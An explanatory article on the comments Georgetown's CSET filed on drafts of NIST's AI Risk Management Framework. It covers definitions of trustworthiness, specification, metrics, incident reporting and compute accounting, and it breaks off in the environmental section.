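# Georgetown CSET's comments on drafts of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

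## What did CSET send to NIST, and at which stages?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, use or evaluate artificial intelligence systems and want to limit the harm those systems can cause. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST developed the text largely in public over eighteen months, issuing a call for ideas, an outline and two full drafts, inviting written comments on each, and holding three workshops.

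The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It sent NIST comments three times, in a completed form in September 2021 and in letters in April and September 2022. Each document is at most a few pages long.

### The mandate from Congress

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and required periodic updates. The framework was to provide standards, guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy systems and for assessing and mitigating their risks. It was also to include case studies, draw on industry practice and align with international standards where appropriate, without requiring the use of any particular product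 or service. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework 25 days after the two-year mark.

Congress told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and named a dozen, including explainability, safety, fairness and ethics. People in the field use several of these words in conflicting ways, so much of what CSET and others later wrote to NIST is about vocabulary.

NIST also designed the framework to suit voluntary use. Its notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily journal, said that it wanted a catalogue of outcomes and approaches rather than a uniform set of requirements. Accordingly, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lets an organisation work through every outcome or choose those that suit its needs and resources.

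### The four Core functions

The practical half of the NIST framework, called the Core, consists of four functions, or groups of activities, named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories and then into subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should reach.

Govern covers the whole organisation. The hospital keeps an inventory of the AI systems it runs, trains its staff in AI risk, and makes its executives responsible for decisions about that risk. Map establishes the context of one system. The hospital writes down the software's task and knowledge limits, which patients it will be used for, and who will check its output. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure means testing the software before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. The hospital might count how many urgent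 scans the software misses and compare the figure across groups of patients. In Manage, the hospital acts on what it has found. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) defines this function as ranking risks and then avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting each one. If the software misses too many cases among older patients, the hospital can stop using it for them.

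NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map and then to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier steps as they learn more. It had listed Govern last in the concept paper to stress that governance must continue throughout a system's life.

### The timeline

NIST opened the process on 29 July 2021 with a request for information (RFI), a public call for views on what the framework should contain. The RFI listed twelve topics and asked for responses by 19 August. A second notice, on 24 August, extended the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021). The workshop dates in the table come from *AI RMF Development* (2021), NIST's page on the history of the framework.

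| Date | NIST's step | CSET's written response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | Completed form, 15 September 2021 |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop | – |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | None found |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft | Letter, 29 April 2022 |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop | – |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with a first version of the Playbook | Letter, 29 September 2022 |
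| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop | – |
| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF 1.0 | – |

The concept paper was an eight-page outline in which NIST proposed the four functions, gave sample categories for each and left the subcategory column empty. The initial draft was the first full version of the framework. The Playbook, which arrived with the second draft, is an online companion in which NIST suggests actions for reaching each outcome in the Core. NIST released its first complete edition on 30 March 2023, two months after version 1.0 of the framework.

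### Who else commented

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has 106 entries, in roughly alphabetical order, and CSET is number 26. There were slightly fewer than 106 distinct commenters, because one trade association has two entries and NIST took down one comment at the request of the organisation that sent it. DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and IBM responded, as did NASA, the research organisation MITRE, the American Hospital Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. Comments also came from the civil rights group Color of Change, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and two organisations that work on extreme risks, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A group of machine-learning researchers that included Dan Hendrycks and John Schulman also responded. Respondents from abroad included Singapore's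 Infocomm Media Development Authority.

The later rounds drew fewer responses, and CSET is listed in both. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about ninety entries, including those from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has about seventy-five, including those from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

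### CSET's three filings

CSET (2021) responded to NIST's request for information (RFI) on 15 September 2021. NIST's response template had a row for each of twelve topics, with columns for comments and requested changes. CSET filled in eight rows and left four blank, including the one on governance. Its main concern was that the framework should keep up with the technology, so it asked NIST to build in a method for regular updates and to make room for general-purpose models, on which developers can build many different products. CSET also wanted standard templates for reporting AI incidents, a link to a scheme for classifying AI systems, and the addition of "specification" to NIST's list of qualities. Specification is the problem of stating a system's objective so that its behaviour matches what the operator intends.

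The file's page header gives the wrong date, 21 November 2019, and names the submitter as "IDSA". The header belongs to a comment template for Draft SP 800-207, an unrelated NIST publication on network security, so someone evidently reused an old form. The contents are clearly from 2021, since CSET answers the questions in that year's RFI and refers to risks that people could observe and anticipate in 2021. NIST's list gives the filing date as 15 September, the last day of the extended period, and gives the same date for more than forty of its 106 entries.

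**The letter on the initial draft, 29 April 2022.** This time CSET (2022) wrote a letter, organised by NIST's questions to reviewers, with line-by-line remarks at the end. CSET's main concern had moved from what the framework should cover to whether people could use it. It asked for clearer terms, more emphasis on documentation, a collection of best practices, and a statement of the minimum an organisation must produce to say it has applied the framework.

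CSET's last filing, a letter of 29 September 2022 on the second draft, contains general remarks, remarks by page, and a separate set of remarks on the Playbook. CSET (2022) began by listing revisions it considered substantial improvements and consistent with its own recommendations. It then objected to how NIST had grouped the qualities of a trustworthy system in pairs, asked NIST to consider AI's environmental costs, and judged the Playbook's guidance too vague to act on.

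The September letter is also the only one of the three that names individuals. It lists Mina Narayanan as the contact for questions. Two footnotes credit Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Critch, a research scientist at UC Berkeley, as outside collaborators, but only on the recommendations about environmental concerns and "compute accounting", which means keeping consistent records of how much computation an organisation's AI projects use. CSET entered its own name as the responder on the RFI form, and the April letter is unsigned, so the individuals who wrote them remain unknown.

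### Did CSET comment on the concept paper?

The concept paper is the only document NIST opened for comment that CSET appears not to have commented on. NIST (2021) asked for emailed feedback by 25 January 2022. No CSET response has turned up on NIST's website or CSET's.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because NIST posted lists of the responses to the RFI and to both drafts, but its development page shows no such list for the concept paper. The public record of comments on the concept paper comes from the commenters themselves. The Future of Life Institute published its own, *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (Aguirre, Brown and colleagues, 2022), as did the software industry association BSA (2022), and a group of UC Berkeley researchers mentioned a January 2022 submission in a later letter. Of CSET's three known filings, only the September 2022 letter, *Comment to NIST on the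 AI Risk Management Framework*, has turned up on CSET's site, and the other two would be hard to find if NIST had not posted them.

NIST says version 1.0 reflects about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, but the three public lists together hold roughly 270 entries. NIST therefore received more than a hundred sets of comments that are not on those lists, and responses to the concept paper probably account for many of them.

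CSET's letters are weak evidence that it did not comment on the concept paper. In April 2022, it referred several times to discussions at NIST's first two workshops but never to an earlier comment on the concept paper. In September, it mentioned "CSET's recommendations" without saying when it had made them. The safest reading is that CSET filed three public comments, and that a fourth is possible but unlikely.

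Besides written filings, NIST credits public forums and many small group meetings with informing version 1.0. CSET's remarks about the workshops suggest that its staff followed them closely, but the filings don't include anything they may have said there.

### What a comment can do

Comments on the AI RMF are advice to NIST. Courts expect a US agency to answer commenters' significant objections when it makes a binding rule, but the AI RMF is not a binding rule. In the Federal Register notice, NIST committed to considering all relevant responses that met its conditions and publishing those that arrived on time. It did not promise to reply to them or to explain why it rejected a suggestion.

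NIST called the process "consensus-driven", meaning that everyone with an interest should have the opportunity to contribute. It described no vote, and it wrote the drafts itself. When it released the initial draft, NIST said that it would incorporate feedback received by 29 April into the next version. It cannot have meant that it would adopt every request, since there were some ninety commenters, with interests ranging from civil liberties to medical imaging. A call for comments also did not guarantee that the right people would respond. Englander and Wang (2021) used their own RFI response to urge NIST to approach research communities directly, especially the AI safety community.

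CSET pointed out gaps, supplied arguments and definitions, and wrote sentences NIST could use in the framework. Even if NIST accepted a suggestion, companies would be free to ignore it. CSET wrote with this in mind. It proposed incident templates that developers "could voluntarily adopt", and it warned that requiring too much information would leave the framework with fewer users. It also mentioned mandatory incident reporting, which exists in aviation and cybersecurity, but such a duty would have to come from regulation outside the framework.

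Later versions of the framework can drop text that NIST added in response to a comment. Congress asked for periodic updates, and NIST is now revising version 1.0. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

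## Which qualities did CSET think a trustworthy AI system needs?

CSET broadly accepted NIST's list of the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. In 2021 it asked NIST to add one more, specification. In 2022 it argued mainly about what the terms meant and how NIST had arranged them. NIST rebuilt the list between drafts, so some of CSET's objections concern wording that lasted only a few months.

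### How NIST's list changed

In its July 2021 RFI, NIST named eight characteristics of trustworthy AI and three separate principles. *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion paper NIST published that October, sorted these qualities into three classes. Developers control the technical ones directly and can measure them with largely automated tests. Assessing the socio-technical ones takes human judgement. The guiding principles are social values that depend too much on context to be measured consistently across settings. NIST kept the three classes in the initial draft of the framework but dropped them in the second.

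| Stage | Arrangement | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| RFI, July 2021 | Eight characteristics, three principles | Accuracy; explainability and interpretability; reliability; privacy; robustness; safety; security (resilience); mitigation of harmful bias. Principles: transparency, fairness, accountability |
| Initial draft, March 2022 | Twelve entries in three classes | Technical: accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security. Socio-technical: explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias. Guiding principles: fairness, accountability, transparency |
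| Second draft, August 2022 | Seven entries, five of them pairs | Validity and reliability; safety; fairness and managed bias; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy |
| AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | The same seven, reordered | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness and managed harmful bias |

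In August 2022, NIST stopped listing accuracy and robustness separately and began to treat them as contributors to validity. For version 1.0, it moved fairness from third place to last on the list and narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias".

### Specification

CSET drew on the work of DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company, which divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. A robust system stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it runs. CSET thought that NIST had already covered robustness and assurance well, but had left a gap on specification. A system can meet the literal objective its developers gave it, but in a harmful or unintended way. CSET's example was a social media algorithm that keeps users on the site by promoting radicalising content.

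Suppose the site's operator wants people to see posts worth their time. Worth is hard to measure, so the developers set the algorithm to maximise minutes on the site instead. For each user, the algorithm predicts how many minutes each post would add and shows the post with the highest figure. If it predicts twelve minutes for a radicalising video and four for a cooking video, it shows the radicalising video.

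To test accuracy, the developers compare the predicted minutes with the actual ones. The algorithm predicted twelve minutes and the user watched for twelve, so it scores perfectly. To test robustness, they check whether the predictions stay accurate for users in another country, and they do. The fault is that minutes watched don't match what the operator cares about, and neither test would detect this. Greater accuracy could even make things worse, because the algorithm would get better at finding whatever keeps people watching longest.

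CSET's definition has a serious problem, however, because it ties specification to the operator's true intentions. Under this definition, a company that cares only about how long users stay on its site has specified its objective correctly, even if those users become extremists. The new characteristic would therefore cover the fault in CSET's own example only if the operator wanted something better than engagement.

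In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit based in Oxford, proposed a wider principle than CSET's. They called it "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", or alternatively "Specification". Because it includes human values, it would cover the company that wants only engagement. But Schuett and Anderljung conceded that values would be harder to put into practice, and thought it most workable to ask organisations to align systems with the intentions of users or operators, which in practice brings their proposal close to CSET's.

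Schuett and Anderljung also noted that NIST had mentioned the alignment of advanced AI in its concept paper but left the passage out of the initial draft. They wrote that the draft did not address alignment with human values and intentions, which is a slight overstatement. The March version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) describes socio-technical characteristics as including whether outputs "are aligned with societal values", but it does not define the idea or give it its own entry.

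Neither specification nor alignment is among the seven characteristics in version 1.0. The nearest wording is in the Manage function, where NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". Because NIST lists purposes and objectives separately, a social media company could conclude that its algorithm meets its stated objective but fails its intended purpose, which is effectively misspecification. NIST also warns, in its discussion of the Map function, that early decisions about a system's objectives can alter its behaviour, but it does not ask what harmful behaviour an objective might reward.

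CSET did not repeat the request in either of its 2022 letters, but five researchers made a similar one in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). They asked NIST to add a question to the Playbook about the perverse behaviour that a system's objectives could encourage, and cited a CSET paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner in support.

### Explainability and interpretability

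In April 2022, CSET told NIST that its definitions of "explainable" and "interpretable" were hard to understand and differed from how machine-learning researchers use the words. CSET said researchers care about the difference between an explainable system, which can give reasons for its outputs, and an interpretable one, whose internal processes people can understand.

NIST's initial draft used the two terms almost the other way round, with explainability referring to how an algorithm operates and interpretability to what its output means in light of its purpose. A bank might, for example, score loan applicants with a large neural network and use a second program to list the main reasons for each score. In the usage CSET described, this system is explainable but not interpretable, because nobody can follow the network's internal calculations. In NIST's usage, an account of those calculations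 belongs under explainability, and telling a loan officer what a score means belongs under interpretability. The bank's engineers and compliance staff could therefore agree that the system must be interpretable but mean different things by the word.

CSET also held NIST to its aim of writing for a broad audience. Few executives would have known how to apply NIST's statements that interpretability "seeks to fill a meaning deficit" and that psychometric instruments could measure how widely people's interpretations differ.

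It is less obvious that machine-learning usage should prevail. NIST was also writing for managers and officials, and CSET asked in the same letter for terms that translate across teams and sectors. NIST pointed out that people often use the two words interchangeably, so there may be no settled usage to adopt, and CSET did not offer replacement definitions. Still, developers do much of the work these words describe, and definitions that nearly reverse their usage are worse than definitions that match it loosely.

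NIST kept its distinction between explainability and interpretability almost word for word in version 1.0. It had already cut the "meaning deficit" and the psychometric instruments from the second draft, and it now added a plain summary: transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why". This made the language much clearer, but NIST didn't make the change of meaning CSET wanted. It still put the reasons for a decision under interpretability, while the researchers CSET had in mind would expect them under explainability.

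CSET thought NIST had defined transparency well, but wanted the definition to acknowledge notification or consent when consumers encounter AI. In version 1.0, NIST says transparency concerns the information available to people, whether or not they know they are dealing with an AI system. It discusses notifying users when something goes wrong, but its transparency section does not call for telling them that AI is present.

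### Risk and trust

NIST wrote in the initial draft that "AI trustworthiness and risk are inversely related". CSET replied that risk and trust are not necessarily the inverse of each other. Trust lets people work more confidently with a system, which can reduce risk, "but not always".

CSET's point does not quite rebut NIST's sentence. NIST could have answered that it had written about trustworthiness, a quality of the system, whereas CSET was writing about trust, an attitude of the user. The harm that follows when someone trusts a bad system does not show that good systems are risky.

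The sentence was still wrong, because NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Both depend on how people use the system. Software that wrongly rejects one loan applicant in 10,000 will harm 100 people over a million applications, while a far less dependable film recommender may harm nobody.

The consulting firm Avanade made a similar point in the same round. It said that an organisation can increase trust just by communicating better, and that systems with more inherent risk, such as driverless vehicles, should be held to a higher standard of trustworthiness. Avanade sent its comments as notes on a copy of NIST's draft, and NIST posted the annotated file.

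NIST removed the claim from the second draft. In version 1.0, NIST says only that approaches which enhance trustworthiness "can reduce negative AI risks". That wording is compatible with everything CSET and Avanade had said.

### Characteristics in pairs

In its comments on the August 2022 draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, CSET welcomed the added definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) but argued that pairing the terms could confuse the engineers and operators who had to apply them. A pair suggests a special relationship or tension between its two members, so readers may overlook tensions with other qualities on the list. CSET wanted organisations to assess each characteristic individually and weigh how it affects the others. It preferred a long list to a misleading short one, especially as people with less expertise came to rely on the framework.

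The seven entries in the second draft contain twelve terms, and NIST paired five of the 66 possible combinations in its headings. Fairness and privacy, for example, were in different entries, although NIST had noted in 2021 that checking for fairness often requires data that some people consider private. A company cannot easily find out whether its hiring software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing the applicants' ethnicity.

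The best defence of the pairs is that NIST was grouping related ideas, not implying that only these conflict. NIST called security and resilience "related but distinct" and explained that security includes resilience. It also warned that tradeoffs among the characteristics are always involved. CSET had not objected in 2021, when the RFI already listed explainability and interpretability as a single item. Readers might just as easily take the paired words for near synonyms, which would also be confusing, but not for the reason CSET emphasised.

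NIST kept all five pairs in version 1.0, despite CSET's request to separate the terms. It did add a discussion of conflicts between qualities that are not paired with each other, which addresses much of CSET's concern about hidden tensions. Making a system more interpretable can compromise privacy or reduce predictive accuracy. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can also make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness.

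### Validity

Under the heading "Valid and Reliable", NIST defined accuracy, reliability and robustness, but not validity. CSET could not tell whether NIST was using validity and accuracy interchangeably. It suggested renaming the section "accurate and reliable", defining validity, or otherwise explaining how the terms relate.

Other readers had to work out a definition of validity for themselves. *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described validity as a combination of accuracy and robustness. That is a reasonable inference from NIST's statement that both contribute to validity, but it leaves out whether the system measures the right thing. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients who most need extra care might buy software that predicts next year's medical bills. The predictions may be accurate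 and remain so at other hospitals. But if poorer patients have smaller bills because they put off treatment, the software is still not a valid guide to need.

For this reason, CSET's first suggestion would have been a poor fix. It would have made the heading match the text, but NIST's list would have lost the only word that prompts readers to ask about purpose.

NIST took the better course in version 1.0 and opened the section with a definition from an ISO standard. Under that definition, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". This defines the process of checking, so readers must infer what validity itself means. But the meaning is now clear enough, and it no longer overlaps with accuracy, which NIST defines separately as closeness to true or accepted values.

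The definition also does part of what CSET had wanted specification to do. If the social media company writes down that users should see posts worth their time, it cannot validate the algorithm by counting the minutes they spend on the site. The company will still miss the fault if it writes down only minutes as the goal.

### Accountability and transparency in NIST's diagram

NIST's second draft illustrated the seven characteristics with a diagram in which, as CSET described it, accountability and transparency "underwrite" the others. CSET said the text did not sufficiently explain this hierarchy and asked NIST either to explain it or to put all seven on the same level.

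There is a good argument for some hierarchy among the qualities. NIST had observed in the draft that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque one is. Checking the other qualities therefore depends on transparency, and a flat diagram would not have shown this.

In its notes on the second draft, Avanade argued that accountability can describe the people and organisations behind an AI system but not the system itself. It proposed giving transparency and accountability separate sections, or grouping transparency with explainability.

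NIST chose to explain the diagram's layout in its caption in version 1.0. "Valid and reliable" forms the base because it is a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST adds in the text that accountability and transparency concern a system's external setting as well as its internal processes, which partly accommodates Avanade's point.

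The explanation isn't entirely consistent. NIST calls only validity and reliability a necessary condition, yet writes a few pages later that "Trustworthy AI depends upon accountability", which sounds like a second necessary condition. But version 1.0 does at least explain why the boxes are arranged as they are, which was the first of the two remedies CSET had suggested.

### The three-part taxonomy

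Finally, CSET asked NIST to document elsewhere the taxonomy of three classes that it had dropped from the framework. CSET argued that the classes had made it easier to compare the terms that different countries and institutions use, which would matter in negotiations over international norms. It conceded that the taxonomy might not be right for the framework itself.

NIST's comparison tables show what CSET meant. In 2021, NIST compared its three classes with principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and a US executive order on government use of AI. Because the classes were broad, each matched something in every column. In the second draft, NIST compared the documents entry by entry. This time it listed no EU match for "explainable and interpretable", and the only match for fairness in the executive order was "Lawful and respectful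 of our Nation's values".

CSET worried this last match implied that fairness and bias were only matters of US law. It suggested adding the order's phrases "responsible and traceable" and "regularly monitored" to the fairness row, and matching privacy with "secure" or "safe" as well. These are rather loose equivalents, which suggests that the comparison had become difficult.

Unlike CSET, the researchers at UC Berkeley approved of the change. Writing a day earlier, they commended NIST for removing a "confusing split" and confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement.

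NIST's drafts support CSET's comments. The initial draft distinguished technical from socio-technical characteristics partly by saying that the latter "require significant human input". Yet it also said that choosing an acceptable threshold for accuracy, a technical characteristic, depends heavily on context, and that choice requires human input too. NIST used transparency as an example of a socio-technical characteristic and then listed it as a guiding principle. Since NIST did not apply its classes consistently, other organisations would probably have struggled to do so.

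The Berkeley researchers objected to the split as a guide for people managing risk, while CSET wanted it to help people compare documents. NIST could have satisfied both by publishing the classes separately, as CSET proposed.

In version 1.0, NIST sided with the Berkeley researchers, stating that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes", and left out the comparison table. The three classes are still recorded outside the framework, in the October 2021 discussion paper on NIST's website. But that paper predates the seven entries, so a negotiator using it would have to work out which class each entry belongs to.

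## How did CSET want trustworthiness and risk to be measured?

In its three filings, CSET made several requests about how to check whether an AI system, such as a hospital's scan-reading software, has NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthiness. Some requests concerned the tests themselves, and others the records and routines an organisation needs before its test results mean much. NIST often accepted CSET's aim but left out the specific tool CSET had proposed.

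### Criteria suited to the context

In the initial draft, NIST wrote that developers could measure technical characteristics such as accuracy with "standard evaluation criteria". CSET wanted NIST to add custom criteria suited to the context. NIST had already acknowledged that the acceptable level of risk varies between uses, and CSET pointed out that the right metric can vary too.

Suppose the hospital tests two programs on 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. One program always answers "no". The other finds 90 of the tumours but also flags 400 healthy patients.

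| Program | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Rival | 90 | 10 | 400 | 95.9% |

The program that always says "no" is more accurate, even though it finds no tumours. Other standard metrics reveal this problem, including recall, the share of tumours found, which NIST had listed in the initial draft. Recall is 0% for that program and 90% for the other. But no standard metric can determine whether finding 90 tumours is worth 400 false alarms. The hospital must decide how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless follow-up. If it counts a false alarm as 1 point of harm and a miss as 20, the program that always says "no" scores 2,000 points and the other scores 600. The other program does less harm whenever a miss is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A company filtering spam might worry more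 about losing genuine messages, and with the same figures it should prefer the program that flags nothing.

NIST met this request. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the version 1.0 chapter on the characteristics of trustworthiness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds for all seven characteristics to human judgement. The initial draft had done so only for the socio-technical ones. NIST also calls for realistic test sets and notes that some failures cause more harm than others. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the four functions, includes the outcome that organisations connect their measurement approaches to the setting in which they use the system, after consulting domain experts and end users.

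NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on the Measure function, goes a little further by suggesting that organisations record why they chose a metric and which others they considered but did not use. An outside reviewer could then see whether the hospital had dropped recall because the result looked bad.

### Data before metrics

The first category of Measure in the initial draft covered identifying and applying appropriate methods and metrics. CSET objected that an organisation must first evaluate the quality of the data behind those metrics.

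Suppose the radiologists who labelled the hospital's test scans missed 20 of the 100 tumours. A program that finds all 100 will seem to raise 20 false alarms, while a program that misses the same 20 will get a perfect score. Accuracy and the hospital's harm score would both favour the worse program, and recall would be the same for both. Choosing a better metric cannot fix this, because the errors are in the labels used to score both programs.

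NIST partly met the request. In version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to document how they collect and select data, including whether the data are representative and suitable. This outcome is in Map, which most users complete before Measure, so they consider the data first. But the initial draft already had a similar outcome in Map. CSET had suggested repeating the point in Measure, and the first category of Measure still has no outcome on data quality.

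In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST does warn that the true answers needed to check a system may not exist or may be unavailable. The Playbook also includes a question under the first Measure outcome about what the organisation has done to improve its data. But a hospital that had never looked for mislabelled scans could answer this question truthfully by saying it had done nothing.

### A minimum for Map

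CSET expected organisations to differ widely in the time and money they would spend on Map, in which they describe a system's purpose, setting and likely effects. It therefore asked whether NIST should define a "minimum-viable mapping" and state which outputs an organisation must produce before claiming to have applied the framework. CSET had used its 2021 form to raise the related idea of marking some information as core and the rest as less essential.

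Map has 18 outcomes in version 1.0, and NIST lets organisations select from them without setting a minimum. A bank can say it uses the framework whether it documents all 18 or only two, so a customer learns very little from the claim. After Map, a bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with an AI system, but the bank decides how much is enough.

A fixed minimum would require the same paperwork from a small clinic and a national bank, though their needs differ, and some organisations would do no more than the list required. NIST also wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and CSET's request for a minimum conflicts with that aim more directly than its other requests do.

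NIST could have defined what counts as applying the framework without requiring anyone to apply it. It could have set a modest minimum, in which organisations document the system's purpose, the people it affects, and the risks they have chosen not to measure. The framework already has an outcome for documenting any risks or trustworthiness characteristics that organisations will not or cannot measure, but it is optional, like every other outcome.

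### Drills as well as plans

In the initial draft, NIST asked organisations to implement plans for monitoring a system after release, with mechanisms for user feedback, appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response and change management. CSET wanted organisations to demonstrate that they could carry out these plans. It compared this to fire safety, where holding drills is better than just having an evacuation plan.

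A drill can reveal flaws in an emergency plan before an emergency happens. The hospital's plan, for example, might say that the head of radiology can switch off the scan-reading software. To test it, a manager could announce one afternoon that the software has begun missing tumours, and time the response. Staff might discover that only the vendor can switch it off, or that nobody kept a list of the scans it cleared that morning. The hospital can also track results from the drill, such as the minutes until shutdown and the share of cleared scans that staff can find and read again.

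NIST partly met this request. The corresponding outcome in version 1.0 still concerns implementing monitoring plans, although NIST added recovery to the list of mechanisms. Other outcomes come closer to what CSET wanted. Under these, organisations should demonstrate that a system is safe and can fail safely, and their safety metrics should reflect how quickly they respond to failures. Staff should also understand who is responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves.

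In the Playbook, NIST suggests measuring response times to errors, the frequency of overrides, and the number and results of appeals. These figures come from real use, so a hospital whose software has not yet failed badly would have few of them. Such a hospital would also learn the most from a drill.

### Incident reports

To estimate how likely a harm is, an organisation also needs to know how often similar systems have failed elsewhere. NIST suggests public incident reports as one source for these estimates, but CSET had explained in 2021 why they were a weak basis. The closest thing to a shared record was the AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. It contained only public information, such as news stories, and often lacked details about the circumstances and causes of a failure.

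A newspaper might report that a hospital's software had missed several tumours. Another hospital using the same product would want to know the software version, the type of scanner, and whether a radiologist had checked the results. If ten hospitals each have one failure after the same scanner update, each may attribute it to chance. They will see the pattern only if they all record which scanner they used and pool their reports.

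CSET therefore asked for standard definitions and templates, and for a recommended format or venue for reports. It also suggested that NIST consider developing the reporting infrastructure itself. It pointed to US government systems in related fields as models. Reporting is mandatory in aviation, cybersecurity, marine transport, chemicals, and occupational health and safety. CSET thought that a reporting system for AI could be mandatory or voluntary, and that it would help regulators see where to focus and encourage companies to improve their products.

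CSET said little about the main obstacle to voluntary reporting. A company that reports its own failure risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors. A template makes reporting easier but does not give the company a reason to report.

NIST met the request in part. Version 1.0 kept the second draft's outcome on identifying incidents and sharing information. It also added an outcome on communicating incidents and errors to those concerned, including affected communities, and on tracking the response. But the framework does not include a reporting template or name a reporting venue, so hospitals, for example, could all achieve these outcomes while using incompatible forms.

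### Classification and short forms

CSET thought organisations should classify a system before assessing it. They would record details such as how widely they deploy it, what data it takes in and what task it performs. They would use this information to place the system in a broad risk category set in advance, which would determine the next step, such as an in-depth assessment. Software that reads medical scans across a country might automatically require one, while a program that books meeting rooms might not. CSET noted that the European Commission and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed risk levels of this kind.

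To classify systems by risk, CSET recommended linking NIST's framework to an OECD scheme. CSET told NIST that it was helping to develop that scheme, so it was not a neutral judge of it. It argued that a company that had already described its system for the OECD scheme should get a risk category automatically, without filling in a new framework.

Ease of use mattered because NIST's framework was voluntary. CSET warned that too many items, questions about information that was hard to get, and the need to consult several sources would put people off. It had tested the usability of several classification schemes and found that a summary table of the main dimensions and categories made a scheme easier to use. CSET gave no numbers for these tests, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. It asked NIST to add two attributes to its design goals: an intended length and a summary rubric for users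 to keep at hand.

NIST partly met the request for classification. Version 1.0 includes a diagram adapted from the OECD scheme, but the diagram shows the stages of a system's life and does not assign risk levels. NIST says that the highest risks need the most thorough process, and that systems trained on sensitive data or affecting people may deserve higher priority at the start, but it leaves each organisation to set its own risk levels.

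In the same form, CSET had given NIST a good reason to be cautious about fixed classes. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot name a single task for it. People would have to classify each product built on the model separately, and they could still miss risks from the model itself.

NIST did not adopt either of the usability attributes. It said its own ten attributes had "remained intact" from the start of the project. The tables of outcomes in version 1.0 give readers an overview, but with 72 entries they are much longer than the quick reference CSET had in mind.

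### Environmental impact and compute

In September 2022, CSET wrongly told NIST that the second draft "does not account for risks" that organisations' AI activities pose to the environment. NIST had named the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and had listed the environmental impact of computing in an appendix on AI-specific risks. It had also included an outcome in Measure on assessing the environmental impact of training and managing models, which is what CSET was asking for. The criticism would have been fairer to the initial draft, which had no such outcome.

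CSET had better grounds for asking NIST to include the environment under "People & Planet", the part of the lifecycle diagram that covers affected people and outside groups. The second draft mentioned environmental groups there, but its list of values for these people to balance covered only civil liberties and rights, equity, and the economy. In version 1.0, NIST added the environment and the planet to that list, and added the planet to the impacts that organisations should document in Map. These changes met CSET's request, although NIST had done much of the work before CSET asked.

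CSET also wanted the Playbook to recommend one method of compute accounting for an organisation to use across its projects and divisions. It gave floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications, as an example of a metric. CSET hoped this would help organisations measure environmental impact and manage the risks of large models.

FLOPs alone are a poor measure of environmental impact. The energy a training run uses equals the number of operations divided by the number the hardware performs per joule. Suppose two companies each train a model with 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. One has old chips that perform 2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so it uses 1.8 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 5,000 kilowatt-hours. The other has newer chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule, so it uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

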